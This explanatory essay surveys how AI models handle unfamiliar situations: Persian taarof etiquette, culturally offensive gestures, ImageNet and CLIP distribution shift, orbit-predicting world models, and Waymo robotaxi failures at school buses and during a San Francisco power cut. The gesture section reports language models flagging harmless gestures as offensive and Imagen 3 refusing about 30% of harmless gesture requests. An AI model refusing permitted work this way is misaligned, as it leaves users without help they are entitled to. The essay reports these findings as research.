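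Some of the correct answers were also based on bad reasoning. When a female co-worker offered GPT-4o some of her lunch, it declined, as taarof requires, but explained that sharing food was inappropriate "given our genders". The custom in this scenario is the same for men and women. In 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in gender, GPT-4o met the expectation 43.6% of the time with women and 30.9% with men, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar difference. Iranians may themselves use more taarof with women, so the difference may not be entirely bias. But if a model refuses food because of a stereotype, its score overstates its ability to recognize taarof.

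### Asking in Persian

When Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score on those that called for taarof rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25.2, Llama 3 gained 12.8 and Dorna gained 11.0. The weights were the same in both languages, so the larger models must already have had much of the knowledge they failed to use in English.

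The native speakers applied taarof even though the standard version, on which they scored 81.8%, was in English. Their results count against the argument, in the models' defense, that an English prompt suggests a conversation between foreigners, who needn't follow Persian custom.

The English scenarios also said that the scene was in Iran. When Sadr and colleagues removed this detail, Llama 3 lost 11.7 points and Dorna lost 4.5, while the scores of the three larger models barely changed. The larger models had made almost no use of the stated location, a failure that better training could fix.

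Persian words probably work where the word "Iran" doesn't because Persian text is full of people refusing tea and insisting on paying. A model that continues a Persian conversation therefore tends to produce the same formulas. English text about offices and restaurants contains few such exchanges, even when the setting is Iran. If so, the models had learned taarof more as a way of speaking Persian than as a fact about Iran. These figures cover only the scenarios that call for taarof, so some of the gain might even come from a general tendency to refuse more often in Persian.

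Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. When GPT-4o was asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange", but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green". The researchers then tested seven models with two-choice questions about things like local names and cities, where one option was always American. The models usually did better, by more than 10 percentage points, when the question was in English and began "I live in Turkey" (or Russia, France or Bangladesh) than when the same question was in the local language and named no country.

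The two results are compatible if the tasks draw on different kinds of knowledge. Answering a question about names or pumpkins takes facts about a country, and the country's name is a good cue for those. Taarof has to be performed, and the language of the conversation may be a better cue for that. The prompts also differed, since "I live in Turkey" describes the user, while "in Iran" describes only the setting. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) examined a third kind of task, questions about values, and found that using a culture's own language typically helped.

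In Veselovsky and colleagues' study, the gap between the two conditions was smaller for the larger Gemma and Llama models. It was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for Gemma 2 27B, and 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for Llama 3.1 70B. However, naming the country also made the models' short stories more similar and more stereotyped.

Veselovsky and colleagues also drew out the unused knowledge by changing Gemma 2 9B's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They recorded the activations as the model read prompts with and without a country, subtracted the average without the country from the average with it, and added the difference to the activations while the model answered new questions. On questions about cities, this raised the share of local answers from 43% to as much as 80%, compared with 100% when the prompt named the country. A difference computed only from questions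 about names still raised the share to 67%. Stories written this way were less stereotyped than those written with the country in the prompt. The method did not change the model's weights, so the local answers must already have been available in the model.

### Examples, fine-tuning and preference training

Sadr and colleagues tried three remedies on Llama 3 8B, one of the smallest models in their study. They measured the results on 105 scenarios kept out of training, 78 of which called for taarof.

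| Remedy | Do the weights change? | Correct where taarof is called for |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 37.2% |
| 12 examples in the prompt | No | 57.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | 59.0% |
| Preference training | Yes | 79.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning on good responses beat the 12 examples by one scenario out of 78, which is no real difference. The examples achieved about the same improvement without changing the model's weights.

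Preference training with Direct Preference Optimization did far better and came close to the native speakers' 81.8%. Llama 3 strongly tended to accept offers graciously. Training on pairs in which "Thank you, I'd love some" is the worse response probably counters that tendency more directly than training on good examples does.

Training doesn't seem to have raised the model's score merely by teaching it to refuse everything. On the 27 scenarios that called for directness, correct answers rose from 17 to 21 with supervised fine-tuning and to 19 with preference training, though a change of two in 27 means little.

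It is harder to tell how far the training generalizes. The whole benchmark draws on 30 types of taarof, so most of the test scenarios probably involved customs that had appeared in training in other settings. GPT-4 wrote some of the training pairs and also judged the results. The trained models still made mistakes. One, playing a child whose elderly neighbour offers strawberries, accepted at once. Another, playing an employee with a seafood allergy whose boss suggests sushi, said it would choose a restaurant without seafood. Many users with an allergy would prefer this answer, but the benchmark counts it as wrong because an employee should at first keep dietary needs to himself.

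Taarof is also only one custom among many. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) applies preference training to Arab customs and lists 42 aspects of social etiquette and 25 of hospitality and home life, from the order of greetings on entering a room to where people leave their shoes. Collecting good and bad responses for every custom in every culture would take an enormous amount of work.

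*NORMCRAFT* (2026) describes a method that takes fewer resources, in which a model writes down up to three norms someone would need to know to understand a situation. One example is a question about the two-step way a guest at an Iranian family dinner responds to an offer of more food. The method could help larger models that know about taarof but don't apply it in English. It requires at least one available model to know the custom.

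No TaarofBench results appear to have been published for any 2026 model. Current models may well do much better than the five in this study, since Gemini 3.5 Flash did about as well as native speakers on implied meaning in English and Chinese. But Persian etiquette is less common in training data than English or Chinese conversation, so this guess could easily be too optimistic.

### Gestures that change meaning at a border

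Gestures can cause the same trouble as spoken conventions. Crossed fingers mean good luck in the United States but can offend people in parts of Vietnam, particularly women. Even with plenty of advisers, George H. W. Bush made a V sign with his palm facing inwards in Australia, where it is an insult.

*Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) compiles 288 pairs of a gesture and a country, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries. About five people rated each pair as hateful, offensive, rude or not offensive. A pair counted as offensive if at least three raters chose a negative label or at least one chose "hateful".

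In the direct test, the researchers named or showed a gesture and a country. Image generators had to refuse to draw the offensive gestures, and language models had to rate how offensive each gesture was. DALL-E 3 refused only 10.7% of the offensive gestures, and 4.5% when the prompt also described a scene. Imagen 3 refused 47.7%, but it also refused about 30% of the harmless ones.

Language models, by contrast, flagged too many gestures as offensive. Gemma 2B flagged 99% of the offensive gestures and 99% of the harmless ones, so its answers did not help tell them apart. GPT-4o, which saw pictures of the gestures, flagged 87% of the offensive ones and 58% of the harmless ones. The 29-point difference is a better measure of its knowledge than the 87%.

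The indirect test used ten gestures that are harmless or positive in the United States, and its questions referred to each one by that meaning. For example, GPT-4o saw a picture of crossed fingers and had to say whether a user could wish someone luck that way in Vietnam. When the gesture was offensive in the country named, GPT-4o approved it 82.8% of the time. When asked to draw a person expressing the same meaning in such a country, such as wishing someone luck, DALL-E 3 produced the American gesture 84.1% of the time and Imagen 3 produced it 60.5% of the time.

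GPT-4o flags most gestures when asked whether they are offensive, but approves most gestures when asked whether they are suitable for wishing someone luck. The two tests cover different sets of gestures, and the second deliberately uses those for which an American default does the most harm. Even so, the contrast resembles the one between Persian and English prompts, because the model seems to use information about offence mainly when the question mentions offence. Real users rarely mention it, since they would already have to suspect that the gesture might offend.

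Larger models made fewer of these errors in some families but not in others. The rate fell from 69.0% for Llama 3.1 8B to 46.6% for the 70B version. For Qwen2.5, it was 32.8% at 7B, 41.4% at 14B and 20.7% at 72B. Gemma 2B, which labelled nearly everything offensive in the direct test, had the lowest rate among the text-only models, at 19.0%.

No one seems to have repeated this study on 2026 models either. The closest test is *SafeGesture* (2026), which measures whether models can judge what a hand gesture means for safety in a given scenario. The strongest model identified 98.4% of the gestures. But when the researchers told a model which gesture it was looking at, it still judged the meaning correctly only 50.0% of the time. The benchmark isn't about cultural differences, and its 4,800 items rest on only 48 separate decisions about the right answer. Still, the results suggest that recognizing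 a gesture is no longer the main difficulty.

### Short clips of people together

People notice much in a social scene besides fixed signals like gestures. For example, they see at a glance whether two people are working together or just standing near each other. Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, compared more than 350 models with people on 250 three-second clips. At least ten people had rated each clip for features such as how far apart the people in it were, whether they were acting jointly and how emotionally intense the scene was.

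The researchers ran each clip through a model and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, rather than asking it questions. Language models can't watch video, so they were given sentences that people had written about the clips. The researchers used 200 of the clips to fit a simple formula that predicts people's ratings from the activations. They then correlated the formula's predictions with the real ratings for the other 50 clips. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

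| Model and input | Facing each other | Acting jointly | Communicating | Emotional intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, video frames | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2, captions | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2, captions | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

CLIP, the image model with the best average, captured which way people were facing very well but was poor at capturing whether they were doing something together. The language models did better on joint action, but they worked from captions whose writers had been told to describe "actions and interactions" and so had already done much of the social interpretation. The difficulty therefore lies in inferring people's relationship from the picture.

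A model's number of weights correlated only weakly with its score (0.11 to 0.35, depending on the feature). But most of these models are small by current standards, and a low score only means that a simple formula couldn't extract the information. A chatbot that can reason about a video might still answer correctly.

Nobody appears to have rerun this study with 2026 models, but several different tests from 2026 give a mixed picture:

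- *FriendBench* (2026) asks how well two people know each other. The best models matched the accuracy of a group of people but leaned towards the answer "stranger" and made less use of visible cues.
- *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (2026) compared ratings of three short cartoons. Models generally agreed with people more about how positive or negative a moment was than about how much it involved the characters' thoughts.
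- Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, had Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni rate how stimulating short videos were, using profiles of real participants. Agreement with those participants was limited, and the models' ratings were too low and too close to the middle of the scale.

Parity on FriendBench suggests that the gap has narrowed since 2025, at least for simple judgements about two people.

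### How far to trust cultural benchmarks

A model's cultural leanings can change with the format of a test. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 survey questions about values to five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they changed only the order of the options, or whether the model answered with a number or in words, the answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries.

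In another experiment, Khan and colleagues revisited a report that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o showed preferences when it had to choose between two countries, but it chose a neutral option every time the researchers offered one.

This criticism is very damaging to surveys of what models value, but less so to TaarofBench, which compares each response with a custom that most native speakers follow rather than asking for an opinion on a scale. Still, DeepSeek V3's jump from 36.6% to 68.6% also came from a change in how the researchers asked. The model has no single level of skill at taarof, and a score should always be reported with the language of the test. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) adds that TaarofBench covers one narrow kind of interaction, so it can't show how well a model understands Iranian culture in general.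 Khan and colleagues found something similar for values, where agreement with a culture on one or two dimensions barely predicted agreement on the rest.

People in a country also don't all share the same norms. Native speakers broke TaarofBench's expectations in 18% of their answers to scenarios that call for taarof, though only 11 speakers were tested. Customs also change over time. In the gesture study, the raters for a country sometimes came from elsewhere in its region, and a single rater who chose "hateful" could outweigh four who saw no harm. Yerukola and colleagues chose this low threshold so that models would avoid offending minorities. The resulting labels are a reasonable guide to what an advertiser should avoid, but they are a poor measure of what most people in a country think.

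A model that treats every Iranian as wanting taarof will annoy those who don't, and it may produce stereotypes like GPT-4o's about men and women sharing food. In the taxi example, a passenger who offers to pay risks little, because a driver who sincerely offered a free ride can repeat the offer. It is harder to recognise when a repeated offer is sincere, and TaarofBench can't test this because every scenario ends with the model's first reply.

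## Prediction on unfamiliar data: photographs and planetary orbits

Models handle Persian etiquette badly, which isn't very surprising because it is rare in training data. Image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture, lost accuracy under a much smaller distribution shift. The new pictures showed the same thousand kinds of object as the old ones and came from the same website. Researchers have since studied whether more data and larger models remove this loss.

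### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that researchers used for years to train and compare classifiers. Its makers searched the photo site Flickr for each kind of object, then paid online workers to pick out the pictures that showed it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, used the same method to collect 10,000 new test photographs from around the same years. Every model they tried did worse on the new photographs. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% for the model that had done best on the original test, and from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet, a much older network.

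With 10,000 photographs, chance explains only about one point of the drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. Developers had spent years tuning their models to do well on the old test, but if overfitting from that tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have gained little on the new photographs. In fact, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

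They could show how much this matters because at least ten workers had looked at each candidate photograph. The selection frequency is the share of workers who picked the photograph for its label. From the same pool, the researchers put together three test sets, all with correct labels:

| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the selection frequencies of the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
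| At random from those with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected for each kind of object | 93% | +2.1 points |

Changing how strictly the pictures were chosen therefore changed the scores by 14 points. It is still unclear why the first new set was harder than the original photographs, which averaged 71% in the votes, because by that measure it should have been no harder. Noise in the votes could explain part of the difference. A photograph that 60% of people would pick gets exactly seven votes out of ten about a fifth of the time. If the new pool held more mediocre pictures than the old test, some of the new pictures that got 70% of the votes were worse than old ones with the same share.

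The difficulty also seems specific to models. In a smaller experiment with another image collection, CIFAR-10, the new pictures that were hardest for models did not noticeably lower human accuracy.

### Accuracy above the trend

Across the models that Recht and colleagues tested, accuracy on the new photographs followed accuracy on the old ones almost in a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

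A model that scores 76.8% on the old test should therefore score about 65% on the new one. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which covers 204 models, defines effective robustness as a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy such a trend predicts. If the trend predicts 65% and the model scores 70%, its effective robustness is 5 percentage points. Without this correction, a classifier would look more robust just because it is more accurate overall.

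A high value doesn't make a model useful. A model that scores 50% on the old test and 40% on the new one is 4.7 points above the trend, but it still gets most of the new photographs wrong. The 2020 study therefore also measures whether a change in training raises accuracy on the shifted data. No model at the time did very well on both measures.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple explanation of why the results form a line, though they don't claim it is correct. Suppose every photograph has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If the difficulties follow a bell curve and every photograph becomes harder by the same amount, strong classifiers lose fewer percentage points than weaker ones. For example, a shift that takes one classifier from 84% to 73% would take a weaker one from 50% to 34% and a very strong one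 from 98% to 95%. On this account, classifiers that improve on the ordinary test lose less accuracy under the shift, even if they have no special resistance to it.

The straight line can't hold everywhere, because it would give a perfect classifier only 90.8% and any classifier below about 18% a negative score. A curve based on the bell-curve account fits better. According to the 2020 study, other kinds of shift may follow other trends, or trends that depend on a model's design. In 2021, a new kind of model scored far above the line.

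### CLIP and drawings of familiar objects

OpenAI trained that model, CLIP, on 400 million pictures with captions, not on ImageNet's labels. CLIP learned to match each picture with its own caption rather than another picture's. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each option, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the one that best matches the picture.

One version of CLIP scored 63.4% on the original ImageNet test and 56.0% on the new photographs, about six points above the 2019 trend. The difference was far bigger on sketches of the same kinds of object, where CLIP scored 42.3%. The trend predicts about 14% on sketches for a classifier trained on ImageNet that scores 68% on ordinary photographs.

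CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its use of language and in the amount and variety of its training data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) describes two studies from 2022 that tried to separate the effects of these differences. Fang and colleagues compared the effects of captions, training method and data, and found that the choice of data played a key role. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on a mix of data sources and found that their robustness fell between that of models trained on each source alone, so adding data from a worse source can make a model less robust.

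The amount of training data alone doesn't explain the gain either. Mayilvahanan and colleagues took LAION-400M, a public web collection, and removed the pictures that least resembled the usual tests. CLIP trained on the remaining 100 million, a quarter of the original number, did about as well as CLIP trained on the full collection. But they chose which pictures to keep with the tests in mind, so CLIP trained on the smaller collection might do worse on other tasks.

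*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested the effect of variety in training data, using controlled mixtures of photographs, paintings, clip art and other styles. CLIP generalized better when trained on more styles. But when the training data excluded the style being tested, accuracy was 33.8% on paintings, 30.1% on sketches and only 4.8% on very rough doodles. The choice of styles mattered too. Sketches helped most with clip art, and once paintings were in the mixture, adding infographics and doodles slightly lowered the score.

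### Drawings in the training data

The web is full of drawings, so a test made of drawings may not be unfamiliar to CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M contained near copies of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP recognised 35% of the sketches that had no close match in its training data and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate.

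The researchers then retrained CLIP without the web pictures closest to the test sketches. For each sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet and deleted every picture in the web collection that resembled the sketch more closely, which removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. Accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still about 30 points above the trend, so most of CLIP's advantage seemed to be a real ability to generalize.

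However, this method removes only drawings that closely resemble a test picture and leaves the rest. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, examined a version of the collection from which the earlier study had removed 12 million pictures. At least 6.4% of the remaining pictures, another 12 million, were drawings, paintings and similar images. They trained a program to recognise such images, using 13,000 web pictures that people had labelled, and assembled a training set of 57 million natural images. CLIP did markedly worse on drawings and paintings when it trained only on this set. A large part of its apparent robustness had come from training on pictures in the same style as the tests.

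Some ability to generalize from photographs to drawings remained, but exactly how much is unclear. The researchers set their program so that 98% of the images it labelled as natural were natural, which means up to about a million of the 57 million may not have been.

More data thus reduced the effect of this shift largely by making the shift smaller. That helps anyone who wants to classify drawings, but it helps less with events that are rare in any collection, such as a robotaxi encountering a power cut. The smaller shift also makes high scores on unusual pictures hard to interpret. The developers of leading models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't filter the data and retrain the model as these researchers did.

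### Different rules that fit the same data

A classifier that recognises elephants by their wrinkled grey skin will do well on photographs and badly on line drawings, which show an outline but no skin. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but not everywhere else. Image classifiers often rely heavily on texture, whereas people easily recognise a simple outline.

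Training data often don't rule out such shortcuts. Suppose every elephant in the training photographs has both the shape and the skin of an elephant. A rule based on shape and a rule based on skin might both score 95% on the ordinary test, but on drawings the shape rule might score 80% and the skin rule 10%. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) described this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Models that score equally on the ordinary test can differ widely on unfamiliar data, because the training data don't determine which rule a model learns. Training data can therefore be underspecified, much as a request can be.

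In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of network to predict the next move in the board game Othello. Every network's top choice was legal more than 99% of the time. They then trained each network further to say which player had more pieces on the board. The weakest network got 79% right and the strongest 97%. Part of this gap comes from the networks' designs, since the same two scored 76% and 82% without the earlier training. But the earlier training helped the stronger network much more, although it had taught both to play legal moves.

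In another test, Vafa and colleagues trained one of the networks to reproduce the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. This suggests that the network had kept enough information to choose a legal move, which was all its original training required.

### A model that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues also used planetary orbits, where physics supplies the correct rule. By Newton's law, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun is

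*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²,

where *G* is a constant, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, and *r* is the distance between them. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Before Newton, the astronomer Johannes Kepler could already predict planets' positions very well by fitting ellipses to their paths, but his ellipses don't tell anyone how strong the force is.

The researchers trained a model with 109 million weights to predict planets' next positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of what one would get by assuming that the planet stays where it is. They then used three tests to find out whether the model would apply Newtonian mechanics to a new task:

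1. They retrained the model on 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our own solar system, and it had to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor.
2. They retrained it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them correct. Three didn't contain the distance at all, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)).
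3. They made 100 small datasets from simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, then retrained a copy of the model on each. The copies often gave different answers for orbits in similar states and similar answers for orbits in very different states.

For comparison, a simple method received the true masses, positions and velocities and looked up the two most similar known cases. The same program recovered Newton's law from this method's answers in all five samples. The data were therefore sufficient for a system given the right quantities, though the orbit model's task was harder because it received only positions.

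Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data presumably included Newton's law many times. The prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and gave the force at ten of them, labelled only as an "outcome". Within one solar system the masses don't change, so the force times the squared distance is constant (0.0212 at two of the known points in the published prompt). One known force is therefore enough to calculate the rest, but most of the models' answers were poor.

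The models had to recognise for themselves that the numbers were forces. This is similar to the taarof case, where larger models knew about taarof but didn't use that knowledge in English. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025. A current model that can write and run code would probably find the pattern.

### What critics found inside the model

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the retraining destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the model's weights, and fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum that estimates the force from the model's activations. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the model's own answers after full retraining. A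 probe that used only the raw positions reached 0.45, so the model must have computed something useful about force.

Internò and colleagues blame narrow data for the damage. In their copy of the retraining set, every star had the same mass, and the model lost information about speed and distance as it adapted. This objection applies to the test on our solar system, which has only one sun, but less well to the second test. Vafa and colleagues drew the stars' masses in that test from a tenfold range and still found no correct formula.

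The probe's estimates were also off by 24.5% on average, so they were much less accurate than Newton's law. A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. Both results can be right, because the activations contained a rough measure of force but the model didn't use it when it had to learn a new task from a few examples.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the way the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so at the start of training, two neighbouring bins were as unrelated as two at opposite ends of the solar system. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the model had only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. The map was too rough for the model to work out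 distances, which it needed to work out forces.

Scaling up was a poor way to compensate for an unsuitable input format. In smaller experiments, the map improved with more data but got worse with more bins. By Liu and colleagues' formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for a map of the same quality. Giving each token a longer list of numbers stopped helping very early.

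Liu and colleagues then gave a model plain coordinates and added noise during training, so that small errors wouldn't build up. When the model could use the last 100 positions, a linear probe could read the size and shape of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, but the force less well. When it could use only the last two, the reverse was true. They describe the first model as Keplerian and the second as Newtonian. Two positions are enough because, over a short time step Δ*t*,

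next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration, which comes from the force, bends the path. A model given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to them, so it has to work out the acceleration.

This remedy depends on knowing the answer in advance. The researchers chose two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law. Every orbit in their data had the same central mass, but the stars' masses varied in Vafa and colleagues' data, and a model can't work out a star's mass from two positions. The Keplerian model also made better long forecasts, so a developer who chose the best predictor would reject the Newtonian one.

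### Good forecasts from incomplete models

Later studies confirm that a model can learn something about physics and still not use it well. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (November 2026), Christou, Kar and colleagues trained orbit models to estimate angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as the next position. This improved the models' forecasts, but the researchers also found that a better estimate of a physical quantity doesn't automatically lead to better long forecasts.

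When the researchers built the general form of the equations of motion into a model that predicts a pendulum's motion from images, its typical error over 20 seconds fell from about 50 degrees to 13. The model still had to learn the details from data, but the researchers had supplied much of the rule.

In contrast, *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that a video model trained only on computer-generated lamps learned to swing the lamp in a real photograph in time with the equation of motion, although its training score did not reward correct physics. However, the model failed to produce the swing from a single frame. The study distinguishes between reproducing a law, working out an object's current state from a picture, and predicting how that state will change, and finds that each can fail without the others. The quality of a forecast is therefore not proof either way of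 whether a model has learned the law.

Systems that act show the same gap. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents that learn an internal model of a simple task, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Some agents earned high rewards even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. For one agent trained on 30 tasks, rewards had almost no correlation with prediction accuracy (−0.11).

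To find out how such agents succeeded, the researchers removed the parts of one agent that estimate rewards and choose actions, then planned its moves using only its internal predictions. When the agent worked from images and predicted poorly, its rewards dropped sharply. The removed parts had been compensating for a bad model of the task. They had learned to compensate on that particular task, so they may help little when the task changes, for example when an agent starts the next level of a game with a wrong theory of how the game works.

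## Robotaxis facing school buses and a power cut

A robotaxi in an unfamiliar situation has to drive on, stop or get help, and any of these can endanger people or block a street, whereas an image classifier that gets an unfamiliar photograph wrong usually just produces a wrong label. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In late 2025, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and many of the cars stood still in San Francisco during a power cut one December evening.

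### A rule about making way for buses

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a sign that swings from the side of the bus) out. By 20 November 2025, the Austin Independent School District had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. One happened while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

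The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in when they recall a product. The fault developed in four steps:

1. Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses.
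2. A new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.
3. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was holding up that bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The software put clearing the way above staying stopped, so the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

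The software had features for school buses, and Waymo says its cars were stopping for them, so they had generally recognised the signals. The trouble arose because a bus that is loading children is both a vehicle to make way for and a vehicle to wait for. A human driver can tell which applies from the lights and the stop arm. Although nothing on the street was new, the software's own predictions had changed, so this was a distribution shift inside the system. Waymo doesn't say whether a trained network or a rule written by engineers set the wrong priority.

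The Atlanta incident that prompted the investigation may have had another cause. Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway that the Waymo car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible, NewsNation reported in *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. If so, the problem was the car's perception or its view of the bus. But children were getting off, and a careful driver could have inferred from that alone that the bus had its signals on.

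### Violations after the software fix

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and sent a correction to the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. The company told Austin ISD about its software updates on 5 November, and the district recorded five more violations in the next two weeks. The latest of these happened on 14 November, when some cars may still have had the old software, so they don't prove that the correction failed.

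A violation on 1 December is harder to explain, because every car had received the update by then. District police said the bus had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute before the car passed, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. Nine days later, Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 cars. All of them already had the update, so the recall documented an earlier fix rather than adding a new one. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the start and end of the school day, but the company refused. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations, as School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

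One of these later cases had a different cause from the one in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

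The assistant's wrong answer was a failure of the support system that better priorities in the software could not have prevented. Perception may also have failed, since the car had to query the assistant about flashing lights in clear daylight. The NTSB has not determined the cause, and its preliminary account doesn't explain why the assistant said no.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the software fix was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents it had counted happened after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

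The correction seems to have helped without solving the whole problem. Most incidents happened after it, but that doesn't mean they became more frequent, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks and the period since then is much longer. In Austin, the district counted 19 violations in roughly 13 weeks and then five in the next eight, a drop from 1.5 a week to about 0.6. Some of those eight weeks were school holidays, so the real improvement was probably smaller.

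### One dark traffic signal and hundreds of them

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. The car sometimes also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the reply before proceeding. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

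A check costs little when one signal is out, but the cars share a limited number of assistants. Suppose that the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and get 12 a minute on an ordinary day. Suppose also that cars ask for confirmation at half of the dark signals they reach. These numbers are invented, but they show how suddenly the system can fail:

| Situation | Requests per minute | Result |
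|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 12 | Prompt answers |
| One dark signal, which a car reaches every two minutes | 12.25 | Prompt answers |
| Power cut, with cars reaching 20 dark signals a minute | 22 | The queue grows by two cars a minute |
| The same power cut, but cars ask at only a tenth of the signals | 14 | Prompt answers |

In the third case, demand is only 10% above capacity, yet after an hour 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to reach an assistant. Waiting cars don't reach more signals, so the queue grows more slowly, but they hold up traffic. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car separately.

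Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator that 829 of its cars were in the area affected by the power cut between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, they had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area.

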